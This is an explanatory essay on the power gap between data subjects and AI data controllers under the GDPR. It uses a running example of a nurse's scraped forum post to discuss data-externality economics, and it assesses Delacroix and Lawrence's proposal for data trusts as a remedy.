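# Power asymmetry between data subjects and data controllers in AI, and how far regulation can correct it

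## Data subjects, data controllers and the rights the GDPR gives

Artificial intelligence systems learn from large collections of text, images and records, and much of this material is about people. Under European law, these people are *data subjects*, and the organisations that decide what happens to the material are *data controllers*. A controller usually knows what it holds, writes the terms and can afford a dispute, while a data subject may not know that the controller exists. The power asymmetry between them consists of unequal information, bargaining power, and ability to leave or enforce rights. How far regulation can correct it is disputed.

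The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the most ambitious attempt so far to correct this asymmetry. It has applied since May 2018, and its 2016 text is still in force, although the EU institutions are negotiating amendments. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on these in October. In 2019 the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that a law of this kind is necessary but cannot reverse the asymmetry by itself. They proposed data trusts, in which people pool their data rights under an independent trustee.

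### Whose data, and who decides

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", who is called the data subject. Dewitte explains in *AI Meets the GDPR* that this definition leaves out very little. The information need not be private or sensitive, and it can be an opinion. In *Nowak*, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The definition does not cover information about companies, the dead or the unborn.

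The contested word in the GDPR's definition of personal data is "identifiable". In *Breyer*, the Court considered a website operator that had collected its visitors' dynamic IP addresses, the temporary numbers that internet providers assign to connections. The operator could not tell by itself whose they were, but German law gave it a way to reach the internet provider's records, for instance in criminal proceedings after a cyberattack. The Court held that this was enough to make the addresses personal data. They would not have been personal data if identifying the visitors had been illegal, or had taken so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant. So deleting the names from a training set does not take it outside the GDPR if the people in it can still realistically be identified.

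A controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing, which covers nearly anything done with data, from collection to erasure. A processor, such as a cloud host, handles data on a controller's behalf. An organisation's role depends more on what it does than on what its contract calls it, so a processor that starts setting the purposes itself becomes a controller. On paper, Article 3 extends the GDPR to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

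### One post, several controllers

Suppose that Ines, a nurse in Ghent, writes on a public forum, under her own name, that she has been unable to work nights since a back operation. The forum's operator is the controller of the post on its site. A company building a language model then wants the forum's pages.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the heads of the national data protection authorities, addressed this step in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) base each party's role on who sets the terms of collection. If the developer hires a scraping firm and gives it documented instructions about sources and categories, the developer is the controller and the firm is its processor. If the developer uses a dataset that someone else scraped, each is in principle the controller of its own part, and the scraper is not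 responsible for the later use. If the two plan the model together and jointly choose the collection criteria, they are joint controllers, and Ines can exercise her rights against either. The guidelines are still a consultation draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October. EDPB guidelines are not strictly binding, though authorities rely on them heavily.

The developer is the controller during training because it decides whether to train a model and on what data. It is harder to say whether Ines's data remain in the finished model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, states that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, or obtain such data through queries, by any means reasonably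 likely to be used. Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model meets this test.

A hospital group then adopts the model to screen job applications. The hospital decides why and how to process applicants' data, so it is the controller at this stage. A developer that only runs the model on the hospital's instructions is a processor for those applications. If personal data remain in the model, the hospital should also make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it unlawfully, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the EDPB's view is that unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of its later use. This rule is generous to developers, because it lets the hospital use the model even if Ines's data went into it illegally.

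Finally, the hospital rejects an applicant. If the applicant is Ines and the model's output mentions her back, she is the data subject of both the output and the decision. More often the applicant will be a stranger, whose CV the model ranks low because of patterns it picked up from thousands of posts like hers. The stranger has rights against the hospital over their own data but no say over Ines's post, and Ines has no say in the decision. The EDPB lists this kind of inference about one person from data about others among the risks of scraping, but the GDPR ties each person's rights to their own data.

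### The legal basis

Any processing of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Private AI developers mostly choose among consent, contract and legitimate interests. The law does not rank them, and the controller decides which to rely on.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The controller must be able to prove it, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Recital 43, part of the GDPR's preamble, comes closest to naming the power asymmetry. It says consent should not be a valid basis for processing where there is a "clear imbalance" between data subject and controller, in particular where the controller is a public authority. It also presumes that consent is not freely given if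 the controller requires it for a service that can be provided without the data.

This protection is limited. A recital guides how the articles are read but is not binding on its own, and this one gives the state as its example, not a technology company. More importantly, a finding of imbalance only stops the controller from relying on consent. The imbalance remains, and the controller may turn to another legal basis that does not require asking the data subject.

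The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to perform an agreement with the data subject. It can justify a chatbot company's use of a customer's question to produce an answer. It fits Ines's case poorly because she has no agreement with the developer that scraped her post. Even for a paying customer, training a later model is hard to describe as "necessary" for answering their question.

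That leaves legitimate interests, which allow processing without consent if the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary and the data subject's interests do not override it. *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a summary of the scraping guidelines by the law firm Reed Smith, describes consent as "effectively off the table" for scraping at scale and legitimate interests as the main avenue. Consent is impractical because nobody can collect it from millions of strangers in advance. But relying on legitimate interests means that Ines's silence counts in the developer's favour and she has to act first.

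Her post raises a further difficulty because it concerns her health. Article 9 prohibits processing health data, political opinions, religious beliefs and several other special categories unless an exception applies, and the controller still needs a legal basis. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB suggests that a Court of Justice ruling, *GC and Others*, may help a controller whose scraper collects sensitive data incidentally, provided the controller has taken measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data.

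### What a person can demand

Articles 13 to 22 contain the data subject's rights.

| Right | What it lets a person demand | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Arts 13–14) | The controller's identity, purposes, legal basis, recipients and storage period, and the source if the data came from elsewhere | The person already has the information; for data from elsewhere, telling people is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
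| Access (Art. 15) | Confirmation that the controller holds her data, a copy, and an account of purposes, recipients and source | The copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, which may include trade secrets |
| Rectification (Art. 16) | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | None of its own; what counts as incomplete depends on the purpose |
| Erasure (Art. 17) | Deletion, for instance of data that are unlawful or no longer needed, or after withdrawal of consent or a successful objection | Freedom of expression, legal duties, research, legal claims |
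| Restriction (Art. 18) | A freeze on use, for instance during a dispute over accuracy | Storage, legal claims, protection of another person, important public interest |
| Portability (Art. 20) | A machine-readable copy of data she provided, or their transfer to another controller | Applies only to automated processing under consent or contract |
| Objection (Art. 21) | An end to processing under legitimate interests or a public task | Compelling grounds that override her interests, or legal claims; no such exception for direct marketing |
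| Automated decisions (Art. 22) | Freedom from solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Necessity for a contract, authorisation by law, or explicit consent |

The controller must answer requests within a month, or within three if they are complex or numerous, and normally free of charge. It may charge a fee or refuse if it can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

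Two features of this list matter a good deal for AI. First, the controller's choice of legal basis determines some of the rights. A developer that relies on legitimate interests must consider Ines's objection if she objects "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation", but it doesn't have to give her a portable copy of her data. Had it relied on consent, she could have withdrawn without giving a reason. Second, under Article 11, the rights from access to portability do not apply if a controller has no need to identify people and can demonstrate that it is unable to, unless the person supplies enough extra information to be found. This provision is clearly useful to a developer with billions of scraped pages.

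All of this depends on Ines knowing whom to ask. The EDPB acknowledges that scraping usually happens without people's knowledge. The disproportionate-effort exception may also release the developer from telling her individually, though the EDPB warns controllers outside archiving, research and statistics not to rely on it routinely. Where the exception applies, the developer must still protect her interests in other ways, including by making the information public. She would then have to come across a notice on the website of a company she may never have heard of.

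### Rights that wait and duties that do not

The GDPR gives data subjects rights, which have no effect until someone exercises them. It also imposes duties on data controllers that apply from the start, whether or not anyone complains.

Article 5 sets out the basic duties. A controller must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect them for specified purposes, take no more than it needs, keep them accurate and secure, and not store them in identifiable form longer than necessary. It must also be able to demonstrate compliance, which puts the burden of proof on the stronger party. Later articles require the controller to build in data protection by design and by default, keep records of processing, notify the authority of a data breach within 72 hours where feasible, and complete a written impact assessment before any processing likely to carry a high risk.

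Ines's right to object to the use of her post helps her only if she finds the developer and writes to it. But the duty to minimise data could lead the developer to filter out health information, or to skip forums that refuse scrapers, before it collects anything. Ines and everyone else on the forum would then benefit without ever hearing of the developer.

Nolan (2023), in *The Individual in EU Data Protection Law*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, criticises how much the law relies on the first method. By giving individuals rights, the law also makes them responsible for defending their own interests and splits enforcement into many single complaints. Nolan does not call the GDPR entirely individualistic, and the duties it places on controllers support that view. But these duties leave much to the controller's own judgement, so without outside checks they are mostly paperwork.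 The controller picks the legal basis, weighs its interests against other people's and writes the impact assessment. It must consult the authority in advance only if the assessment shows a high risk that it has not mitigated, and it must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives only "where appropriate".

### Who enforces it

Each member state has a supervisory authority, an independent public body that can demand information, enter premises, order a controller to comply with a data subject's request, order erasure, ban processing altogether and impose fines. An AI developer may well fear a ban more than a fine.

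Ines can complain, free of charge, to the authority where she lives or works or where the infringement took place. If three months pass without news of progress or an outcome, she can take the authority to court. But the Belgian authority may not run her case. If a company processes data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case and is the company's sole point of contact. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB issues a binding decision. This spares companies from dealing with a separate regulator in every member state, but it makes people across the EU dependent on the staff and priorities of one national office. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority must deal with it directly.

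The GDPR sets two tiers of fines. Breaches of organisational duties, such as record-keeping, security and impact assessments, carry a maximum of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, the legal bases or data subjects' rights, or for defying an authority's order, the maximum is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. In both tiers, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €4 billion in the higher tier. Within these limits, the authority must keep each fine proportionate to the case.

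A fine does not compensate Ines, so she would need to claim under Article 82, which gives anyone who has suffered material or non-material damage from an infringement a claim against the controller or processor. She can sue a company in her own country's courts. Under Article 80 she can also appoint a non-profit body to complain or go to court for her, and to claim compensation where national law allows it, though the article does not cover making access requests or objections in her name. Member states may, but need not, let such bodies bring complaints and court actions without an individual's instruction. If several controllers took part in the same unlawful processing, each responsible one is liable for the whole of the damage, so she does not have to work out their shares. She still has to show that there was damage and that the infringement caused it, which is hard for an individual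 when the infringement is one post among billions in a training set.

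## Why data subjects and data controllers are unequal in power

A single post among billions is a poor basis for a lawsuit. It is also worth next to nothing to the company that trains a model on it, because the value lies in the billions. Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, build their diagnosis on this difference in scale. Their argument has six premises:

1. Controllers gather data from many people, so they can afford to invest time and expertise in processing them.
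2. Each data subject gives data, knowingly or not, to many controllers. Some of these are data brokers, companies that trade in personal data and that most people never see. Nobody has the time or expertise to work out what each controller is doing and why.
3. Harm builds up from many small decisions. Any one of them may be trivial, but together they can change the course of a life. Remedies after the event suit large, separate wrongs, so they fit this kind of harm badly.
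4. Owning the data would not give people control over them, and neither would a contract with each controller.
5. People need some say in how others see them. A society that lets organisations exploit the loss of that say fails to treat its members as moral equals.
6. People differ in the risks they accept and in what they want their data to be used for, so one set of rules cannot suit everyone.

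These premises better support the claim that regulation is necessary than the claim that it cannot reverse the asymmetry by itself. They show that individuals are bad at defending themselves, but a supervisory authority has investigators and lawyers, and it can ban a practice that no data subject has noticed. Delacroix and Lawrence can reply that even an excellent regulator would apply one balance of risk and benefit to everybody. That is a good reason to give people more choice, but a weaker reason to think that regulation must leave them powerless. Whether it does depends a lot on what authorities do in practice.

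Controllers' scale and people's lack of time are empirical matters, and a cheap software assistant that read every privacy notice and answered it competently would weaken the point about time. Whether harm builds up is also an empirical question, but it is hard to test because no single decision shows the build-up. Delacroix and Lawrence argue that it happens but do not measure it. Whether remedies fit such harm depends on the law at the time, and easier collective redress would change the answer. No survey or experiment could settle the claim about moral equality.

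That moral claim rests on what Delacroix and Lawrence call the "social self", the version of a person that others see and that the person has at least partly shaped. Ines, the nurse in Ghent, may tell her friends about her back operation but not a future employer. A data trail can take that choice away by revealing more to strangers than she would tell a friend. Delacroix and Lawrence borrow the term "social cruelty" from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who applies it to the wrongful use of someone's vulnerability to attack their sense of self. Society holds doctors and lawyers to high professional standards because they could exploit similar vulnerabilities. A data controller usually has no personal relationship with the people it affects, which makes the responsibility easier to avoid.

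"Cruelty" seems too strong a word for a badly targeted shoe advertisement, but it fits better when a hospital's software rejects job applicants for reasons nobody explains to them. The argument still needs its moral premise, because if the only harm were lost money, a tax or a payout could settle the matter.

### Why ownership is a poor substitute for control

One popular proposal is to give people ownership of their data. Its appeal comes from home ownership, where visitors need the owner's consent and a court can stop those who enter without it.

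Delacroix and Lawrence think personal data are better compared to a river, an analogy they take from the legal scholar Barbara Evans. People whose land borders a river share rights in the water with their neighbours upstream and downstream, and the public interest may limit everyone's use. Medical data already work somewhat like this. When the law lets researchers refuse a patient's request for erasure, Delacroix and Lawrence compare it to a right of navigation that overrides a right to irrigate. If lawmakers did create property rights in personal data, those rights would probably be shared and limited in a similar way.

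The analogy has limits. A farmer who takes water upstream leaves less for everyone downstream, while copying a post leaves the original in place. Landowners along a river also have some power, since they can sue a polluter. So the analogy shows that ownership would give less control than its supporters hope, but not that it would be useless.

Delacroix and Lawrence provide the two further arguments that claim needs. First, money is a poor remedy for this kind of harm. Second, ownership protects only people who can monitor what they own. A landowner can at least see the river, but very few people have the time or knowledge to monitor their data.

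### The case for contract

Delacroix and Lawrence cite the American law professor Eugene Volokh for the opposite view. In a 2000 article, Volokh argued that people can protect their privacy through contract. He warned in the subtitle of the "troubling implications" of a right to stop others from speaking about you. This worry is serious because a right to suppress true facts could restrict journalists and historians as well as advertisers, whereas a company that has promised confidentiality has agreed to keep quiet. Contracts also allow for people's different preferences, which Delacroix and Lawrence care about too.

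*Beyond consent*, an article on consumer protection law, traces consumers' weak bargaining power to the cost of information. A controller drafts its terms once and reuses them, so each extra contract takes it almost no work, while the consumer has to study every new set of terms. If a company's lawyers spend 100 hours on terms for ten million users, that is less than a twentieth of a second per user. A user who spends twenty minutes reading those terms has put in far more time per contract than the company, and cannot change them.

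If enough customers care about privacy, competition may get them better terms without individual bargaining, at least from services they knowingly choose. It does nothing about data brokers, which don't depend on the goodwill of the people in their files, or about the developer that scraped Ines's post. The forum could forbid scraping in its own terms, and it has more bargaining power than Ines does, but it may prefer to sell the posts.

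Delacroix and Lawrence also object on principle to a purely contractual approach, which they think would compromise commitments on which liberal democracy rests even if bargaining worked. Readers who reject this objection can still accept the point about bargaining costs.

### Information, bargaining, exit and enforcement

A law can correct one part of the asymmetry and leave the others untouched, so it helps to look at the four parts separately.

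The first inequality is in information about what data a controller holds and what it plans to do with it. Ursic (2019), in *Uncontrollable*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, treats control as awareness of a situation plus the ability to influence it, so a person who does not know about the processing has no control over it. Fisher and Streinz, in *Confronting Data Inequality*, place the inequality earlier, in the power to decide what becomes data. A law corrects the inequality in information if people can find out who is using their data, and for what, without having to suspect it beforehand.

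More information can also mislead people. Ursic distinguishes actual from perceived control and cites research by Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein. They found that detailed privacy settings can reassure people so much that they reveal more sensitive information to more people. Offering many privacy settings is therefore weak evidence that users have gained power.

Bargaining is the ability to change the terms, so data subjects can bargain only if they, or someone on their side, can get the controller to do something different from what it had planned. Clicking "accept" or "refuse" does not count, because the controller wrote both options.

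Exit means being able to stop a controller's use of one's data by leaving, without losing too much. People who depend on a platform for work or friends may have too much to lose. People whose data is held by a scraper or a broker have no account to close. Even after a person leaves, the controller may keep the copies it has already made.

Enforcement is the ability to make a controller obey the law. Delacroix and Lawrence note that using one's data protection rights takes considerable knowledge, and that challenging a decision takes so much effort that people do it only for the most serious ones. Small harms are even harder to remedy, because a claim is only worth making if it costs less than the harm did. If a million people each lose €20, it makes no sense for any of them to spend €500 on a claim, even though their total loss is €20 million.

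### What other people's data reveal

Economic work on *data externalities*, the effects by which one person's data reveal information about others, suggests that data subjects lack more than time and advice. Even a patient, well-informed person with a good lawyer might not have as much power as a controller.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from users whose traits are correlated, making each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone in the basic model knows how strong the correlations are and how much each user values privacy, so nobody is ignorant or careless. "Leaked information" about a user is how much the data reduce the platform's average squared error when it estimates that user's trait.

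Suppose, in a simplified version of their model without the random noise, that the trait is a nurse's tendency to take sick leave, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The values for Ines and her colleague Bram have a correlation of 0.8. With no data, the platform's best estimate for Ines is the average, 0, and its expected squared error is 1. If Bram shares his data and his value is *x*, the best estimate for Ines becomes 0.8*x* and the expected squared error falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Bram's data accounts for 64% of the variance in Ines's trait before she has decided whether to share her own.

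Suppose that Ines would want €100 to reveal the trait in full, and that she values partial losses in proportion. Selling her data would now reveal only the remaining 36%, so the platform can buy them for €36. She has already lost the other €64 worth of privacy without payment, and refusing to sell won't restore it. The same reasoning applies to Bram once Ines sells. The platform can therefore get both people's data for €72, less than the €100 it would pay for one person's. In the noisy model of Acemoglu and colleagues, two people's data also cost less than one person's, but only once the correlation exceeds about 0.85.

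If *n* other people share their data and every pair has the same correlation ρ, they reveal a fraction *n*ρ² / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) of the variance in Ines's trait. With ρ at 0.8, this gives:

| Other people who share | Variance in Ines's trait already revealed | Left for Ines to bargain over | Lowest price she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | €100 |
| 1 | 64% | 36% | €36 |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | €29 |
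| 3 | 74% | 26% | €26 |
| 10 | 78% | 22% | €22 |
| Ever more | Approaches 80% | Approaches 20% | Approaches €20 |

Most of the damage comes from the first person who shares. Later people add less because their data largely repeat what the platform already has. The last 20% is specific to Ines, so her colleagues' data can't reveal it, however many of them share. Eleven such people would together receive about €241, although each values full privacy at €100. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that when more people share, the price of any one person's data falls or stays the same.

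People say that they value privacy and then give their data away for very little. This does not prove that they are indifferent to privacy, although some economists take it as a sign that they do not value it much. In the model, even people who value privacy highly sell their data cheaply, because others have already revealed most of what they wanted to protect. Inattention and confusing choices may produce the same behaviour, as Ursic points out, and watching what people click cannot tell these explanations apart.

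Competition between platforms does not reliably help data subjects. Acemoglu and colleagues find that it can raise data prices somewhat, because users spread across platforms and reveal less about each other. But it can also leave users worse off overall, because they lose the benefits of being on the same service.

Correlations much weaker than 0.8 can be enough to do harm in large groups. One of the paper's examples has two groups of ten people, with a correlation of 0.05 within each group. People in the first group value their privacy slightly less than the platform values their information, so they always sell it. If people in the second group value their privacy five times as much as the platform values their information, a correlation of about 0.08 between the groups satisfies the paper's condition for a market that does more harm than good.

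In the model, it is efficient for all users to share their data if each of them values privacy less than the platform values the information. The externality then only moves money from users to the platform. That transfer still matters for an argument about power, which concerns who gets the benefits as well as how large they are.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) shows that the externality can also be positive. In its model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells them to a company that sets prices. If consumers have similar tastes and already know them well, data from some of them mainly help the company charge the others more. But if a shared health shock has distorted everyone's impression of a new therapy, other people's reports help each patient correct for the shock, and the company learns nothing from them about a patient who has not sold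 their own data. A rule that simply reduced data sharing would prevent this benefit too.

They also find, more surprisingly, that removing names protects people from personalised prices but takes away what little bargaining power they had. When the intermediary collects data without identities, the payment to each person shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. The total it pays out stays below a fixed limit, while its profit keeps growing in proportion to the number of people. When it also collects identities, each payment stays above a fixed minimum as long as tastes are partly individual, much like Ines's last 20%. Truly anonymous data also fall outside the GDPR, so the people behind them have no data rights to bargain with.

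AI training differs from these models in that a scraper makes no offer and the price is zero from the start, but one refusal still achieves little. If Ines objects and the developer removes her post, the model may still learn from other nurses' posts what a back operation tends to mean for night shifts. Her objection usefully protects details specific to her, including her name and her exact words, but it gives her almost no leverage over the developer.

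Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a technical remedy. A trusted mediator would collect everyone's data, remove the parts that reveal anything about people who do not want to share, and pass on only the transformed data of those who do. In their model, society is never worse off under this scheme than in the ordinary market. But the mediator can remove the correlations with Ines's data only if it has her data, so she would have to hand it over to keep it private. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs a fully reliable mediator but leave that problem aside, though it is a large one that any proposal for an intermediary has to face.

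### Is the relationship with the controller the right target?

The externality is also a reason to doubt the diagnosis. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Viljoen distinguishes vertical data relations, between a person and the organisation that collects the data, from horizontal ones, between people whom the data connect. Viljoen argues that data law leaves out horizontal relations, as do proposals to treat data as property and proposals based on individual dignity.

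The developer could give Ines everything she wants from it, including an account of what it is doing, fair pay and the freedom to leave at any time. None of this would help the stranger whose job application the hospital's software ranks low because of patterns in posts like hers. If that is the harm, making data subjects and controllers equal in power would not remove it. Ines might even side with the developer, since she would share in the proceeds.

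This criticism applies only partly to Delacroix and Lawrence. They reject ownership, but their concern for the social self is a dignity argument of the kind Viljoen finds incomplete. However, they also want people to act together and believe that society may require people to contribute some data to a greater good. Viljoen's account is a useful correction because it shows that a group of data subjects could gain power and still use it at other people's expense.

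*From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* moves further from individual bargaining. It treats data protection law as a form of public utility regulation that shapes the whole system in which data circulate, and so gives more weight to the duties of controllers than to the rights of individuals.

### Which asymmetry the GDPR is meant to counter

Ducuing (2025) makes a more basic criticism in *Data Protection Without Romance*: there is no clear and agreed account of the power asymmetries data protection is supposed to address. Competition law, consumer law and the EU's newer digital laws all deal with the power of large companies, and they can work together only if each has a defined task. Ducuing sees the task of data protection law as countering power through "data control", and the article's subtitle refers to the asymmetries the GDPR "does counter".

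This is a fair challenge to Delacroix and Lawrence. If the asymmetry includes a company's wealth, market share and political influence, the GDPR cannot reverse it, and no one should have expected it to. Their claim is interesting only if it concerns something the GDPR tries to do. The GDPR clearly addresses information and enforcement, through access rights and the powers of the supervisory authorities. It partly addresses exit, by letting data subjects object or withdraw consent. It hardly addresses bargaining, since it limits what a controller may impose but gives data subjects no part in negotiating the terms.

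Giving people more control over data can also give them more legal duties. Ducuing (2025) argues in *The Preservation of the Heterogeneity and Autonomy of Data Protection Law* that the GDPR and EU laws on data markets offer individuals different kinds of control. The market laws also make data subjects more likely to count as data controllers themselves. Someone who manages data with the new tools could then take on duties written for organisations, without gaining anything like an organisation's resources.

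### Should duties grow with power?

If scale is the source of the asymmetry, the largest controllers could carry the heaviest duties, as Graef and van Berlo (2021) argue in *Towards Smarter Regulation*. They observe that data protection law applies to all firms without adjusting their obligations to market share, so customers of powerful firms are less effectively protected because competition restrains those firms less.

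Graef and van Berlo model their proposal on EU competition law. Since a 1983 judgment against the tyre maker Michelin, the Court of Justice has held that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair competition, so a practice that is lawful for a small firm may be unlawful for a dominant one. They think authorities could read the GDPR in a similar way without a new law. The GDPR already requires stronger safeguards for riskier processing, and market power could count as part of the risk. They also want authorities to direct more of their enforcement at powerful firms.

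A 2025 policy brief from the Martens Centre, the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, combines a similar idea with deregulation. It proposes regulating organisations with significant "data power" and leaving the rest unregulated or lightly regulated until they acquire it. The brief openly accepts some lesser risks in exchange for growth and innovation. Graef and van Berlo's proposal to raise the duties of the strongest firms does not require lowering anyone else's.

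Market power may be the wrong measure of a controller's power over data subjects, though. Lynskey describes data power as mainly the power to profile people and influence how they form opinions, which may overlap with market power but is distinct from it. A small scraping company can hold data on most of a country's adults without dominating any market. The special responsibility that competition law places on dominant firms has also been vague. Graef and van Berlo themselves report that courts referred to it for years without making clear what it required, and that critics complained that extra duties for "super-dominant" firms punished size instead of conduct. A similar test in data protection law would give well-funded controllers another point to litigate.

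A size threshold would also be easy to get around if small firms had much lighter duties. A small company could collect the posts and sell the dataset to a large developer. The developer would still have its own duties, but the collection Ines might have wanted to prevent would already have happened.

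## The data trust proposed by Delacroix and Lawrence

Heavier duties might restrain the developer that scraped Ines's post, but they would not give her a say in what it does. Delacroix and Lawrence want her to have a representative who can refuse on behalf of her and enough other people for the refusal to matter. They chose the trust as the legal form. A *trustee* holds rights and must use them for the benefit of someone else, the *beneficiary*. The person who puts the rights into the trust is the *settlor*. When parents leave money with a trustee for a child's schooling, the parents are the settlors and the child is the beneficiary.

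English courts developed the trust about 700 years ago, partly for crusaders who had put their land in someone else's name before they left and could not get it back. The common law did not help them, because the other person was the legal owner. Delacroix and Lawrence think data subjects today similarly have too few legal remedies.

### How the trust would work

Members of a data trust are normally both its settlors and its beneficiaries. They pool their GDPR rights, especially access, portability and erasure, and independent trustees exercise these rights under the trust's written terms.

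Suppose Ines joins a trust of 30,000 care workers, whose terms allow members' data to be used for medical research but not for software that screens job applicants. The trustees check that the data she brings are hers to give, and not, say, doorbell camera recordings of her neighbours. They ask each controller what data it holds about the members. If a university wants the data for a study that fits the terms, the trustees use the right to portability to supply them. If a recruitment company is using the data, the trustees demand that it erase them. The trustees have bargaining power because they can supply or withdraw well-organised data on 30,000 people.

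On a social network, Ines would state which trust she belonged to instead of clicking through the terms, and the network would treat her data as it had agreed with the trustees. If 30,000 members each spend twenty minutes reading new terms, they spend 10,000 hours in total and cannot change them. A lawyer working for the trustees might need 100 hours and could negotiate amendments. Delacroix and Lawrence point to the freehold land societies of 19th-century Britain, whose members pooled their money to buy the land each of them needed in order to vote.

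Besides protecting data subjects, a trust could make useful data easier to share. Researchers often ask for consent while patients are waiting for a diagnosis, which is a bad time to think about data. A patient who already belonged to a trust would have settled the question earlier. Supermarket loyalty cards could give diet researchers better records than surveys, in which people misreport what they eat, but the cards' terms do not usually cover medical research. A trust could approve this use in advance, across several card schemes.

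The trustees do not have to store any data themselves. They could pay another trust to do it, or leave the data where they are and only exercise members' rights over them. The choice matters legally because a trustee who decides how to process members' data may become a data controller, with all of a controller's duties.

Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts because people disagree about risk and about what their data should be used for. One trust might give data to medical researchers for free, while another might seek the highest price. Ines could switch trusts if her views changed or her trustees disappointed her. Lawmakers would still set limits for all trusts and might require them all to share certain health data.

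### Four conditions

Delacroix and Lawrence say that such a system can thrive only if trusts are easy to found and members' data are secure and portable between computer systems. Trustees must also be able to get the data erased from any system.

Making trusts easy to set up makes it harder to keep their data secure, because few people know how to build secure systems and a small new trust is unlikely to employ one of them. Delacroix and Lawrence sensibly suggest that trusts rent storage from commercial suppliers, but some trusts might then depend on the same companies they are supposed to bargain with.

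Delacroix and Lawrence concede that the GDPR's rights to portability and erasure fall short of what a trust needs. When a controller relies on legitimate interests, people have no right to portability (Article 20), and the controller can refuse erasure (Article 17) if its own interest prevails. The right of access (Article 15) covers all of a person's data, but the copy may arrive in a format that another system cannot easily read.

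These limits matter most against the developer that scraped Ines's post, which is where she most needs help. The developer relies on legitimate interests, so her trustees could find out what data it holds but could not move the data and might not be able to remove it. The trustees could do more against the forum, where she has an account and a contract.

Speed is another problem. A controller has a month to answer an access request, while Delacroix and Lawrence imagine software that answers in milliseconds. If the trustees approached 200 controllers for each of their 30,000 members, they would make six million requests. Controllers are not ready for this. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a 2018 study in which Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten found that a substantial proportion of the organisations they asked for data broke the law in their replies. Some large organisations said they had never received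 an access request before.

### Loyalty, care and profit

A trustee owes the members a *fiduciary duty*, a duty of undivided loyalty to their interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of care, which requires reasonable care to avoid reasonably foreseeable harm.

Suppose a trustee licenses members' records to an insurance company for research, at a fair price and with good safeguards, and the insurer secretly pays the trustee €50,000 for arranging it. No member is worse off, so a claim based on lack of care would probably fail. But the trustee has still breached their fiduciary duty by taking the money. A duty that can be enforced without proof of harm is useful in data protection, where people often find it hard to show what harm they have suffered.

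If a member brings a claim, Delacroix and Lawrence explain, the burden of proof also shifts to the trustees, who must show that they sought to promote the members' interests prudently, impartially, openly and with undivided loyalty. A court can supervise the trust and intervene for its beneficiaries. Ines would therefore have a stronger position against her own trustees than against most of the companies that hold her data.

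Trustees can be paid for their work, but trust law restricts other profits from the trust. Lau, Penner and Wong (2019), in *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts*, describe this rule as a ban on unauthorised or secret profits, and point out that a trustee can even be one of several beneficiaries. A company that founded a data trust and drafted its terms could therefore give itself a share of the income. So trust law alone does not guarantee the independent trustees that Delacroix and Lawrence have in mind. The terms of the trust, or a regulator, would have to require them.

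### Could the controller itself be loyal?

Delacroix and Lawrence argue that the company collecting the data should not be the trustee, because it cannot be undividedly loyal to people while pursuing its own interest in their data. They credit Lilian Edwards, a British scholar of internet law, as the first to see that trusts could suit personal data. In a 2004 article, Edwards proposed that the law should imply a trust whenever people share data, with the collector as trustee. Delacroix and Lawrence add that she mainly used the trust to justify a "privacy tax", which a government could levy without any trust.

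The American constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin has had more influence with a related idea. His *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015) defines an *information fiduciary* as someone whose relationship with another person gives them special duties. His models are doctors and lawyers, and he would add companies such as Facebook and Google. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy, traces the idea to his own 2004 book and a 2001 article by Ian Kerr. In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill along these lines.

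Balkin did not want the duties to be too broad, because online companies might then be unable to make any money from data. Delacroix and Lawrence think this concern reveals a flaw in his proposal, because a company that earns money from its users' data has a conflict of interest. A doctor may charge for treatment, but has the same kind of conflict if they take a commission on the drugs they prescribe. Delacroix and Lawrence also object that the proposal protects only people who have a relationship with the company, so it would not cover Ines's dealings with the developer.

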